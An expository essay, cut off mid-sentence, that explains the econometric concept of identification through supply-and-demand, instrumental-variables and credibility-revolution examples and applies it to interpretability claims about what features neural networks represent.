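# Identification Strategies from Econometrics and Claims about What Neural Networks Represent

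## What it means for a claim to be identified

Identification is a concept from econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates relationships from data. A claim is identified if unlimited evidence of the kind available, combined with stated assumptions, would leave only one possible answer. Economists encountered the problem of identification in the early twentieth century, when they tried to draw demand curves from market records, and they still disagree about which of the assumptions that solve it are credible.

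Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, has a version of the same problem. Training adjusts the many numbers that determine a network's behaviour, and no engineer decides in advance what its internal quantities stand for. When researchers say that a language model represents sentiment, or the state of a board game, they are relying on assumptions to choose one description of those quantities over others that may fit the same measurements. Econometricians have argued about such assumptions for roughly a century, and their textbook example is a market with a supply curve and a demand curve.

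### Supply and demand

A demand curve gives the quantity that buyers would take at each price, and a supply curve gives the quantity that sellers would offer. Market records contain only the prices and quantities at which the two curves crossed, and a line through those points need not be either curve. Philip Wright noticed in 1915 that an apparently upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by a moving demand curve. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of what economists mean by identification, treats this as the first recognition of the problem. *What Do Statistical "Demand Curves" Show?* (Working, 1927) explained that the points lie near the demand curve if supply shifts more, and near the supply curve if demand shifts more.

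Collecting more data does not solve an identification problem. *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (Koopmans, 1949) illustrates this with a prankster who knows the true equations. Suppose that true demand is q = 10 − p + u and true supply is q = 2 + p + v, where q is quantity, p is price, and u and v are unobserved shocks that average zero. The prankster adds two-thirds of the demand equation to one-third of the supply equation and presents the result, q = 7.33 − 0.33p plus a blend of the shocks, as demand. He then adds two-fifths of demand to three-fifths of supply and presents the result, q = 5.2 + 0.2p plus another blend, as supply. The false demand curve slopes down and the false supply curve slopes up, as they should. Every price and quantity that satisfies the true pair also satisfies the false pair, so no number of observations would expose him. An investigator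 could catch him only with further knowledge, for example that the shocks to demand and supply are independent of each other, since the blended shocks would not be.

Weather offers a way out. Let w measure how good the growing season was, let it affect supply alone, and leave out the shocks to keep the arithmetic short:

- demand: q = 10 − p
- supply: q = 2 + p + 2w

Setting the two equal gives p = 4 − w, and putting that price back into the demand equation gives q = 6 + w. A unit of better weather lowers the price by 1 and raises the quantity by 1. Buyers in this model do not respond to the weather itself, so the whole change is a movement along their demand curve, and the ratio of the two responses, 1 divided by −1, is its slope. (Economists call w an instrumental variable.)

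No mixture of the two equations can pass for this demand equation, because including any supply would bring in w, which the model excludes from demand. A mixture can still pass for supply. Adding −½ times the demand equation to 1½ times the supply equation gives q = −2 + 2p + 3w, which fits every observation as well as the true supply equation does. Weather that shifts supply therefore identifies the demand equation but not the supply equation. If weather had no effect on supply, it would identify neither.

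The calculation leans entirely on an exclusion restriction, the assumption that an outside factor affects the outcome only through the variable under study. Here it means that weather changes the quantity people buy only by changing the price. Suppose this is false, and fine weather also makes people want 0.5 more of the good per unit of w. Demand becomes q = 10 − p + 0.5w. The market now settles at p = 4 − 0.75w and q = 6 + 1.25w, and the same ratio, 1.25 divided by −0.75, comes to −1.67. The true slope is still −1. An analyst who trusts the exclusion restriction would report −1.67, and nothing in the records would contradict the report:

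| | Weather affects demand directly | Weather affects supply only |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | q = 10 − p + 0.5w | q = 12.67 − 1.67p |
| Supply | q = 2 + p + 2w | q = 2 + p + 2w |
| Price | 4 − 0.75w | 4 − 0.75w |
| Quantity | 6 + 1.25w | 6 + 1.25w |
| Fall in quantity after a tax of 2 per unit on sellers | 1 | 1.25 |

These are only two of the possible accounts, since any demand slope b fits the same prices and quantities if weather has a direct effect of 1.25 + 0.75b on demand. Their predictions differ only when someone changes the market, as with the tax in the last row, and that is usually when people want to know the slope.

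### The definitions

In this example, the estimand, which is the exact quantity the study sets out to learn, is the slope of the demand curve. To explain when evidence settles an estimand, *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) distinguishes a structure from a model. A structure is a complete account with every number filled in, like either column of the table. A model is the set of all structures the investigator's assumptions allow. Each structure implies one probability distribution for the observed variables. Two structures are observationally equivalent if they imply the same distribution, and a model identifies a structure if no other structure in the model is observationally equivalent to it.

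Let θ be the unknown parameters and P_θ the distribution of evidence they imply. The parameters are identified if different values always imply different distributions, that is, if θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) applies this same condition to explanations of neural networks. A single quantity is identified under a weaker condition, that it has the same value in every structure equivalent to the true one. The demand slope can therefore be identified in a model where the supply curve is not.

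An equivalence class is the set of accounts that cannot be distinguished using the evidence. An identifying restriction is an assumption that shrinks this set. In the market example, the exclusion restriction reduces a line of possible slopes to one. A parameter is point identified if the evidence and assumptions leave a single value, and partially identified if they narrow it to a set or range. Lewbel gives a case where the data narrow a parameter to the two roots of a quadratic equation, and knowing its sign would determine which root is correct. In the market example, an analyst who assumes that weather's direct effect on demand is small, but not necessarily zero, gets a range of slopes.

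Lewbel counts more than two dozen terms for kinds of identification and argues that they share one idea, that the evidence uniquely determines what the researcher wants to know, θ. He writes φ for whatever a researcher could learn from unlimited data of the available type, and calls θ identified if φ uniquely determines it. He admits that this definition is a little circular, because something has to count as known before anything else can be identified. Whether θ is identified also depends on what φ includes. For example, some linear models are not identified from averages and covariances alone, but are identified if φ also includes third moments, which measure how lopsided a distribution is.

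Anyone can get a unique answer by assuming enough. Koopmans and Reiersol thought "scientific honesty" ruled out choosing assumptions for that purpose. They wrote that a model should rest on prior knowledge of the phenomenon and possibly on simplicity, never on the wish to identify whatever the researcher cares about. They also noted that restrictions only just sufficient to identify an equation, such as the weather restriction, cannot be tested with the data, although restrictions beyond that minimum can be.

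### Precision, fit and validation

Koopmans separated identification from sampling error by supposing that the investigator already knows the full probability distribution of the observations, which no finite sample can reveal exactly. Whatever that knowledge would leave unsettled is an identification problem. Precision concerns the error that comes from having only a finite sample. In the market where weather shifts demand directly, ten thousand more harvests would bring the estimate closer to −1.67, which is the wrong value, and leave it with a tiny margin of error. In a market where the exclusion restriction holds, with the shocks put back in, the slope is identified, but ten harvests would give only an imprecise estimate of it.

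Predictive fit can't distinguish the two accounts in the table either, because both forecast next year's price from next year's weather equally well. Koopmans and Reiersol observed that such forecasts don't require knowing the structure, since the relations p = 4 − 0.75w and q = 6 + 1.25w are always identified and are enough as long as the market keeps working as it did. The structure matters when part of it changes.

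Validation means checking an account against evidence that did not go into building it. It can eliminate accounts that fail, but it cannot choose between two that both pass, and observationally equivalent accounts pass every check of the relevant kind. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which urges interpretability researchers to disclose their identifying assumptions, states that "Validation is not identification." Lin and Liu read ten interpretability papers and found that five offered a validation score, such as how faithfully an explanation reproduces a network's behaviour, as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needs. Three more did so in part, and none of the ten had a section on identifying assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand, so the counts don't show how common the practice is in the field, but the distinction between validation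 and identification does not depend on them.

### Activations, features and mixing

A language model turns text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and passes them through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector that a layer produces for a given input. A feature is a direction, or a subspace of several dimensions, in the space of possible activations that is proposed to represent one concept.

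Much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea has roots in a 2013 observation that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed direction stood for gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the present wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues. They found five papers using the term by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025.

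The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent every feature they use as a single direction, is false. Some language models, for instance, arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version, that this holds for some features, is hard to refute because any counterexample can be counted among the other features. Lee and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is true or false only for a stated model, layer, feature and set of inputs. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) reaches a related conclusion by asking which changes to a representation change only how it is described. The answer depends on the version of the hypothesis, so the paper regards the hypothesis as a family of claims.

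One member of the family says that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature on that input. Write h for the activation, put the directions side by side as the columns of a matrix W, and list the strengths in a vector z. Then h = Wz. Now take any invertible matrix R, meaning any linear mixing that a second matrix R⁻¹ can undo. Since R⁻¹R changes nothing,

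h = Wz = W(R⁻¹R)z = (WR⁻¹)(Rz).

The right-hand side has the same form as the original, with new directions, WR⁻¹, and new strengths, Rz, and it gives exactly the same activation for every input.

Suppose h has two dimensions, the first measuring how formal a sentence is and the second how positive it is, and some sentence has h = (3, 1). One description of this sentence is formality 3 and positivity 1. Another uses the sum of the two, which is 4, along the direction (½, ½), and their difference, which is 2, along the direction (½, −½). Adding 4 × (½, ½) to 2 × (½, −½) gives (3, 1) again. The preference for formality and positivity as concepts over their sum and difference comes from the person reading the numbers.

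Koopmans and Reiersol's second example, factor analysis, has the same identification problem. Psychologists use factor analysis to explain scores on a battery of tests by a few underlying abilities. Without further restrictions, the data determine the matrix linking abilities to scores only up to multiplication by an invertible matrix. To address this, the psychologist Thurstone required that each ability play no part in a certain number of tests, a restriction similar to the sparsity assumptions that interpretability researchers now use.

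Better training does not remove the ambiguity. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes a result that, for GPT-type models and classifiers trained on labelled examples, even perfect optimisation on infinite data determines the representation in the second-to-last layer only up to an unknown linear transformation. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) similarly finds that classifiers with enough capacity do best by recovering the variables underlying the data up to linear mixing. Matching the recovered representation to individual concepts requires further conditions.

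Mixing can also change the network itself. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) points out that if an invertible matrix Q transforms a layer's output, the next layer's weights can absorb Q⁻¹ and the final output stays the same. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different activations. The amount of this freedom varies across the network. According to Yao and colleagues, it is large for the query and key vectors inside a standard attention head, whose products determine how much a model draws on each earlier word. The angle between two key vectors is then a property of one set of weights, not of the function those weights compute. They accept the reply that training delivers one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about that network, but ask anyone making a more general claim to show first that the geometry recurs across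 training runs.

### Three claims in one phrase

"The network represents X" can mean that X is decodable from the activations, that the network uses X, or that X is one of the network's own variables. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) found a similar range of meanings across philosophy, neuroscience and computer science. In the loosest usage it describes, any state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter usages require that the information be in a format the system could use, or that the system actually use it.

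Decodability is the easiest of these claims to establish. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict X from activations, and as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, high accuracy means that the activations contain the information. The claim also holds under mixing, because a linear probe can adjust its weights to cancel any invertible change of coordinates. But for the same reason, decodability can't single out one set of variables. In the two-number example, a probe can read off formality, positivity, their sum and their difference perfectly. Méloux and colleagues trained a probe on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the probe still predicted whether film reviews were positive with better than trivial accuracy.

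To claim that a network uses information is to claim that later computation depends on it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares this to navigating with a map of Toronto, which relies on the map's information about the streets, whereas mopping up milk with the map does not. Networks do carry information they do not need. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and others in which a probe's accuracy poorly indicated how much the property affected the model's behaviour. The usual test for use is to change the activation and see whether the output changes as expected.

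Reading a concept and changing it can require different directions, which is easy to miss because computers store both as lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose that concept X lies along (1, 0) and concept Y along (1, 1), so that h = (x + y, y). Subtracting the second number from the first recovers x, so the probe's direction is (1, −1). Raising x by 1 without changing y requires adding (1, 0). Adding the probe's direction instead raises x by 2 and lowers y by 1. Yao and colleagues note that researchers routinely treat the two kinds of direction as interchangeable, and that doing so assumes a particular geometry.

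In *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use the example of refusal to show how little we can conclude from each test. If activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a harmful request, refusal can be decoded there. If editing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the edit has that effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

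A claim about the network's own variables says that X is one of the units in which the network really carries out its computation. Sparse autoencoders are models trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Lin and Liu list the assumption that such a claim needs in their case, which is that the dictionary matches the network's true basis and not an arbitrary rotation of it. Mixing puts this claim in doubt, and testing whether the network uses X does not settle it. Suppose that a later layer outputs the formality score. That layer can be described as reading formality or as averaging the sum and the difference. If a researcher raises the sum by 1 and holds the difference fixed, formality rises by ½ and so does the output, so the sum passes the test as a variable that the network uses.

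Restrictions can break such ties. Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on a network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. As Lee and colleagues recount, the probes were only 62 to 75 per cent accurate at telling black pieces from white, but 99 per cent accurate at telling the pieces of the player about to move from the opponent's. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one description into the other, so they carry the same information. If we assume that features are linear, we should choose the "mine and yours" description, but whether the network uses it depends on whether that assumption is true of the network.

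### Where networks differ from markets

Koopmans and Reiersol noticed that economists observe the outside variables in their equations, such as rainfall or income, whereas psychologists never observe the abilities behind test scores and do not know in advance how many there are.

Interpretability researchers are in the psychologist's position but have far better tools. An economist knows what price and quantity are but not the equations that connect them. A researcher with a network's weights has all the equations exactly and can read every activation on any input. The researcher can also change one activation and rerun the same input with everything else held fixed, whereas an economist can't rerun last year's harvest. In Lewbel's terms, φ can include the activations and the results of experiments on them as well as the network's answers. Nobody collects all of this evidence, because interventions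 take time and computing power, but almost all of it could be collected in principle.

Unlimited reading and editing of that layer would not show which description is right, because the pairs (W, z) and (WR⁻¹, Rz) give the same h on every input and can express the same edits to h. To prefer one pair, a researcher has to add an assumption about what features are like, for example that only a few are active at a time.

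## Restrictions imposed by assumption and restrictions defended by research design

In the market example, the analyst could estimate the slope of demand from the data only by assuming that weather does not affect demand directly. Economists in the 1940s expected economic theory to provide such assumptions. By the 1980s many economists no longer believed the results, and some began looking for assumptions they could defend using knowledge of how their data were produced.

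### The Cowles Commission

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, complained that economists wrote down exact equations, compared them with measurements and simply judged whether the match was good. Facts eventually contradict any exact equation, so he proposed that economists state a theory as a claim about the joint probability distribution of all its variables, which statistical tests could reject. The observations need not be independent, because a whole run of yearly figures can count as a single draw from that distribution. He also gave mathematical rules for recognising when the data would not give a unique estimate of the parameters.

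The Cowles Commission, the research group in Chicago where Koopmans worked, applied this approach to systems of equations for entire markets and economies. Its economists separated endogenous variables, which the system determines, from exogenous variables, which come from outside it, and used theory to decide which variables to exclude from each equation. Lewbel notes that restrictions on the unobserved shocks can also identify equations, but that most of this early work relied on exclusions.

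Koopmans's 1949 paper includes a rule for counting exclusion restrictions. In a linear system of G equations with no other restrictions, an equation can be identified only if it leaves out at least G − 1 of the system's variables. In the two-equation market, the demand equation meets this condition because it leaves out the weather, but the supply equation fails because it leaves out nothing. In a model with fifty equations, each equation must leave out at least 49 variables. Meeting the condition does not guarantee identification, because the excluded variables must also matter elsewhere in the system. Counting the exclusions also does not test whether they are true.

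Haavelmo called economists' explanations "artificial inventions" and denied that they were hidden truths awaiting discovery. He thought every quantitative theory should come with a description of the experiment that would test it, and regretted that most economists never wrote theirs down. Hoover and Juselius, in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, call this analogy with experiments the linchpin of his method for observational data.

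### "Incredible" identification

In 1960 the economist Ta-Chung Liu objected that economic behaviour depends on many more variables than the models included. Modellers had left variables out to simplify their equations, and then counted the omissions as restrictions. If the missing variables were put back, the equations would no longer be identified, although the system as a whole might still forecast well.

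Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, credited Liu's "classic article" and took the argument further. He called the identification of large macroeconomic models "incredible", meaning that nobody could take it seriously. One of his reasons was that many of the equations describe choices made by the same people. A household decides how much to work, spend and save at the same time, so a variable that in theory affects one of these decisions belongs in the equations for all of them, but modellers specified the equations one at a time. Dozens of choices that may each be sensible, such as including Easter in an equation for the demand for ham and leaving out most other prices, can add up to a set of restrictions that nobody would defend as a whole.

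He also doubted that the exogenous variables were exogenous. One version of the FRB-MIT model of the American economy had more than ninety of them. Some, such as farm prices and the volume of exports, were treated as exogenous because explaining them would have taken the modellers too far from their main interests. Others, such as the Federal Reserve's discount rate, were treated as exogenous because the government sets them, even though it does so partly in response to the economy.

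Expectations also made exclusions hard to defend. The temperature in Brazil does not affect how much Americans like coffee, but Americans who read about a frost there may stock up before the price rises. The weather then affects American demand directly and cannot be excluded from it. Economists can restore the exclusion by assuming that the temperature matters to buyers only through the best possible forecast of the price, but this replaces one assumption with another. Christiano (2012) uses the same example to explain why Sims thought such exclusions were not useful.

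Sims accepted some exclusions, such as leaving weather out of the demand equation for grain because it affects supply and has little effect on demand. But he thought that large models had too few restrictions of this quality for their many equations. Sims (1982) described the rest as "mainly simplifications", which modellers had chosen to avoid conflict with the data. Setting a coefficient to zero because the data allow it can improve a forecast, but it cannot help with identification because it adds no information beyond the data.

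His alternative was the vector autoregression, a system in which each variable depends on past values of all the variables, and theory isn't used to exclude any of them. But Leamer (1985) pointed out that economists were still drawing causal conclusions from these systems. For example, they concluded that a rule making the money supply more predictable would have had little real effect. A forecasting system can't support such a conclusion without some further restriction.

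### Fragile results

*Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics* (Leamer, 1983) compares the applied econometrician to a farmer who sees that crops grow better under trees where birds roost and concludes that bird droppings are good for crops. A second farmer concludes from the same data that shade is good for crops.

Leamer split the uncertainty of an estimate into two parts, S + M. S is the sampling uncertainty, and M is the uncertainty about the size of the bias, for instance from omitted or badly measured variables. More data reduce S but not M. The data contain no information about the size of this bias, so the researcher has to judge it on other grounds.

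In practice, he wrote, economists fitted many models, perhaps thousands, and reported the ones they liked. He called the assumptions behind the chosen model "whimsical" because other assumptions would have served equally well. His remedy was sensitivity analysis, reporting how the conclusion changes over a range of assumptions. If minor changes in the assumptions reverse the conclusion, it is fragile and nobody should believe it.

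He demonstrated this with murder rates in 44 American states in 1950. A regression on all his variables implied that each execution prevents about 13 murders, with a standard error of about 7. He then imagined five researchers with different views about which variables had to stay in the equation. Each could drop the other variables or combine them in any way, and Leamer worked out the lowest and highest estimates that each could reach:

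| Imagined researcher | Variables that must stay | Lowest change in murders per execution | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 | −0.86 |
| Rational maximiser | Punishment and economic | −15.91 | −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 | 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic | −25.59 | 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social | −17.32 | 4.10 |

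"Let's Take the Con Out of Econometrics" estimates the effect of executions on murders under five sets of prior beliefs about which variables belong in the regression. Under two of them, every specification finds deterrence, but under the other three, some specifications find that executions increase murders. Leamer thought any inference from these data was too fragile to believe.

*What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, a reply to Leamer, shows that his extreme bounds are functions of a standard test statistic for dropping variables, and argues that they provide no new information. It adds that using the bounds involves arbitrary choices, much like the selective reporting they were meant to replace.

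A more basic limitation is that the bounds cover only the assumptions someone thought to vary. States with many murders may impose the death penalty because of them, and Leamer said he had ignored this possibility. Such reverse causation could bias every regression behind the table. The rational maximiser's range, the narrowest of the five, is no better protected against this bias than the others.

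### Checking the methods against an experiment

In the mid-1970s the National Supported Work programme offered jobs lasting 9 to 18 months to people with very poor prospects, including women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high-school dropouts. It assigned the jobs at random among qualified applicants. LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, saw that the random assignment made it possible to check econometric methods against a known answer.

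He first compared trainees with the randomised control group. Training raised women's earnings in 1979 by $851 and men's earnings in 1978 by $886, in 1982 dollars. He had 600 trainees and 585 controls among the women, and 297 and 425 among the men. He then set the controls aside and estimated the effect as an economist without an experiment would have done, by comparing the trainees with people from two large surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS). These are some of his estimates for men, in dollars:

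| Comparison group | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Growth in earnings since 1975 | Adjusted for all observed variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised controls | 886 | 798 | 847 | 662 |
| PSID | −15,578 | −8,067 | 425 | −1,228 |
| CPS | −8,870 | −4,416 | 1,714 | −805 |

The choice of method made little difference with randomised controls, but with the survey groups it could turn an estimated gain into a large loss. The trainees and the survey groups were very different to begin with. In 1975 the male trainees earned about $3,000 on average, compared with about $19,000 for the men from the PSID and $14,000 for those from the CPS.

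LaLonde also asked whether the usual tests would have led an economist to the right estimate. If a method makes two groups comparable, it should find no difference between their earnings before the programme. One group of women in the PSID, all on welfare and out of work, passed this test about as well as the experimental controls, but gave an estimate about $2,100 too high. Another group gave an estimate of $870, within $20 of the experimental result, but an economist would have rejected it because the women's earlier earnings differed from the trainees' by about $1,500.

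More elaborate methods, which modelled how people came to enter the programme, needed exclusion restrictions or assumptions about the shape of the error distribution. LaLonde tried several sets of excluded variables. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reports that none was clearly easier to defend than the others and that the estimates again varied widely.

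Opinion shifted in 1999, when Dehejia and Wahba recovered LaLonde's data on men and came close to the experimental result. They used a subset of men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794, and compared the trainees only with similar men from the surveys.

Imbens and Xu reanalysed these data with ten estimators, including several based on machine learning. These estimators require overlap and unconfoundedness. Overlap means that for every kind of trainee there are comparable people in the other group. Researchers can check for overlap and improve it by dropping people who have no counterpart. Unconfoundedness means that among people with the same recorded characteristics, being a trainee is unrelated to what a person would have earned without the training. This is the identifying restriction, and researchers cannot test it directly with the data.

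With the CPS as the comparison group, all the estimates were positive and several were close to $1,794. After Imbens and Xu improved the overlap, the estimates moved closer together and centred on the new experimental benchmark of $1,911. With the PSID, better overlap also brought the estimates closer together, but they were all negative, against a benchmark of $306. The margins of error were wide enough that this gap could be due to chance. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the modern estimates were also negative.

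Even the success with the CPS looks partly like luck. When Imbens and Xu estimated effects for men with different characteristics, the estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment and from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the full CPS comparison group, so the average was right even though many of the estimates behind it were wrong. The methods also found large "effects" of the training on earnings in 1975, before it began. Imbens and Xu conclude that economists can now reliably estimate the difference in earnings between trainees and similar non-trainees, but that this difference is the effect of training only if unconfoundedness holds. Without the experiment, an economist could not have known which comparison group gave the right estimate.

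### Four research designs

*The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2010) argues that applied work improved because economists began paying attention to research design, which means finding variation whose known origin can be used to defend a causal claim. Angrist and Pischke think sensitivity analysis also helped, but much less.

Angrist and Pischke illustrate the older style with Isaac Ehrlich's work on the death penalty, which the US Supreme Court cited when it allowed executions to resume in 1976. Ehrlich knew that executions and murder rates might affect each other. His instrumental variables for the chances of arrest, conviction and execution included past police spending and the share of the population that was not white, but he did not explain why they were suitable. His critics mostly disputed his use of logarithms and his choice of years.

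The most direct design is randomisation. It requires that assignment be unrelated to what people's outcomes would have been with or without the treatment, and researchers can defend this requirement because somebody ran a lottery and recorded it. In Tennessee, the STAR experiment randomly assigned more than 10,000 pupils to classes of different sizes. Some pupils later moved into smaller classes and others dropped out of the data, so the lottery did not guarantee that the groups stayed comparable. A later analysis that accounted for both problems still found that pupils learned more in small classes. Leamer argued that experiments and other studies differ in degree, and Angrist and Pischke agree. He illustrated this with a joke about a technician who gives fertiliser only to the shaded plots because his calculator overheats in the sun.

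Regression discontinuity uses a rule with a cut-off. Israeli schools cap classes at 40 pupils, so a year group of 39 usually sits in one large class and a year group of 41 in two small ones. Angrist and Lavy compared schools on either side of such cut-offs and found better results where classes were smaller. The comparison is valid only if families just above and just below a cut-off are alike in other respects, or differ only in ways that change smoothly with enrolment. Because the rule is public, researchers have to establish whether anyone could take advantage of it. The same design fails in Chile, where the cut-offs are multiples of 45 and most schools are private, because wealthier children more often attended schools just past a cut-off.

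Difference-in-differences compares how two groups change over time. Between 1975 and 1978, average earnings rose by $2,910 among LaLonde's male trainees and by $2,486 among the men from the PSID. The difference of about $424 measures the effect of training only if the trainees' earnings would also have grown by $2,486 without it. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. There was reason to doubt it here, because the trainees were younger and their earnings had fallen just before they joined, so they would probably have recovered somewhat anyway. Angrist and Pischke find a better case for parallel trends in a comparison of murder rates in the United States and Canada. The two rates had moved roughly in parallel for decades and continued to do so through sharp changes in American policy on the death penalty.

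### Instrumental variables and the draft lottery

The instrumental-variables design applies the ratio from the market example to other questions, replacing the weather with another variable. During the Vietnam War, the US government drew birthdays by lottery and called up men whose birthdays came out early. Joshua Angrist used this lottery in 1990 to estimate how military service affected men's later earnings.

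Write Z = 1 for a man whose number made him eligible for the draft and Z = 0 for one whose number did not. Let D be 1 if he served and 0 if he did not, and let Y be his earnings. The ratio is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) ÷ (E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0]),

where E stands for an average. Among white men born in 1950, those eligible for the draft earned about $436 less in 1981 than the others, and were 15.9 percentage points more likely to have served. Dividing −436 by 0.159 gives an effect of service of about −$2,740 a year. The standard error is about $1,320, so the estimate is imprecise.

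Not all eligible men served, and some ineligible men volunteered. Imbens and Angrist worked out in 1994 what the ratio measures when this happens and the effect of service differs from man to man. They needed four assumptions:

- Independence: eligibility is unrelated to what men would have earned, and to whether they would have served, under either lottery result.
- Exclusion: eligibility affects earnings only through military service.
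- Relevance: eligibility changes how many men serve.
- Monotonicity: no man would serve if ineligible but stay out if eligible.

Now divide the men into four types. Compliers serve only if they are eligible. Always-takers serve in either case, never-takers serve in neither, and defiers serve only if they are *not* eligible. Independence implies that each type is equally common among eligible and ineligible men. Eligibility does not change whether always-takers and never-takers serve, so by the exclusion restriction it does not change their earnings either. The whole difference in earnings therefore comes from the other two types:

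- difference in earnings = (share of compliers × their average effect) − (share of defiers × their average effect)
- difference in service = share of compliers − share of defiers

Monotonicity rules out defiers, and relevance ensures that there are compliers. The share of compliers then cancels, and the ratio equals E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier], where Y(1) is what a man would earn if he served and Y(0) what he would earn if he did not. Imbens and Angrist called this the local average treatment effect.

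Without monotonicity, the ratio can have the wrong sign. If 30 per cent of people are compliers who gain $100 from a treatment and 10 per cent are defiers who gain $500, the difference in average outcomes is $30 − $50 = −$20 and the difference in treatment rates is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. The ratio is therefore −$100, although both groups gain from the treatment.

In the draft lottery, the local average treatment effect applies to the compliers, the men who served because of their number and otherwise would not have. They were about 16 per cent of the group. The effect does not cover men who would have volunteered anyway. Nobody can list the compliers by name, because each man had only one number and we can't observe what he would have done with another. Researchers later disagreed about how useful it is to know the effect on such a group.

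The four assumptions have different kinds of support. Relevance can be checked in the data. Independence rests on the public drawing of birthdays, although officials mixed the capsules badly and birthdays late in the year were drawn early too often. Monotonicity is plausible because it is hard to see why being called up would keep a man out of the army.

Exclusion is the least secure of the four. Some men with low numbers stayed in college to postpone the draft, and the extra education may have raised their later earnings. If eligibility raised average earnings by $100 in this way, the ratio would be off by 100 ÷ 0.159, or about $630. A given violation of the exclusion restriction biases the estimate more when the instrument has a smaller effect on the treatment.

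### What makes a restriction credible

Lewbel points out that identification always requires a model, even in an experiment. Research design therefore does not free economists from assumptions, but it changes the reasons they can give for them. A restriction is credible to the extent that there are reasons to believe it other than the need for identification, and most of the exclusions Sims criticised had no such support.

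The best grounds for defending a restriction are usually records of how the variation arose. Other people can look up the history of a government lottery or a published limit on class size, including what went wrong, such as the badly mixed capsules in the draft lottery.

Researchers also need to know the subject, especially to defend exclusion restrictions, because even a perfect lottery can affect people through more than one channel. This knowledge is harder to make complete. Someone who knows how draft deferments worked will think of college as one such channel, but there may be another that nobody has thought of.

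Researchers can also test what a restriction implies. Eligible and ineligible men born in 1950 had almost identical earnings in 1969, before the draft could have affected them, which supports independence. This similarity does not support the exclusion restriction, because men who went to college to avoid the draft would have done so only after learning their lottery numbers. A failed test can be strong evidence against a restriction, but a passed test rules out only some of the ways it could be false, as LaLonde's results for women on welfare showed.

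Finally, studies can support one another if they would go wrong for different reasons. Leamer calculated that averaging two equally uncertain studies with unrelated biases halves the variance due to bias. A larger sample of the same kind would not reduce that variance. The research on class size comes close to having unrelated biases. Pupils who left the Tennessee experiment might have distorted its results, but they could not have produced the jump in test scores at the Israeli cut-offs.

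## Objections to the credibility revolution and the replies

Angrist and Pischke searched the EconLit database for phrases that economists use when they defend a design, such as "identification strategy" and "control group". They got 19 hits for 1970 to 1989 and 742 for 1990 to 2009. They admitted that an author who writes "research design" may not have a good one, but they saw the shift as part of a credibility revolution. By 2010 several well-known economists were objecting, including Leamer and Sims, whose own complaints had helped start the revolution. Most of the objectors accepted that a lottery is random but disputed what economists can learn from one.

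### An answer to a question nobody asked

Deaton (2010), in *Instruments, Randomization, and Learning about Development*, imagines World Bank economists who want to know whether railway stations reduce poverty in Chinese cities. They write P = γ + θR + v, where P is a city's poverty rate, R is 1 if the city has a station, and v covers everything else. Richer cities are more likely to have stations, so the economists look for an instrument. They might use the government's choice of certain cities for an infrastructure zone, or an earthquake that destroyed some stations.

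Deaton's premises are that θ differs from city to city and that each instrument averages θ over a different set of cities. The zone gives the average for cities that built a station because they were in the zone, and the earthquake gives it for cities that lost one. He concludes that economists who start by looking for an instrument let it determine their estimand, and have no reason to expect that estimand to be the one the Bank needs. He compares them to someone who lets a lamp shine anywhere and then says that whatever it lights up is what they were looking for. He accepts local estimates, but he objects to averaging over cities that nobody described in advance, when the differences between cities could show how stations reduce poverty.

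An average can also conceal effects that cancel out. Heckman and Urzua (2010), in *Comparing IV with structural models*, recommend a rule they call Marschak's Maxim, which is to choose estimators for their ability to answer well-posed economic problems with minimal assumptions. They compare instrumental variables with structural models, which set out how people choose and what follows from each choice. The lecture version, Heckman and Urzúa (2021), *Comparing IV With Explicitly Formulated Economic Structural Models*, uses American teenagers who can drop out of high school, graduate, or take an exam for an equivalency certificate called the GED. If the exam becomes easier, some people switch to the certificate. Some of them would otherwise have dropped out and others would have graduated, so the instrumental-variables estimate is

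(share who would have dropped out × their average gain) + (share who would have graduated × their average gain).

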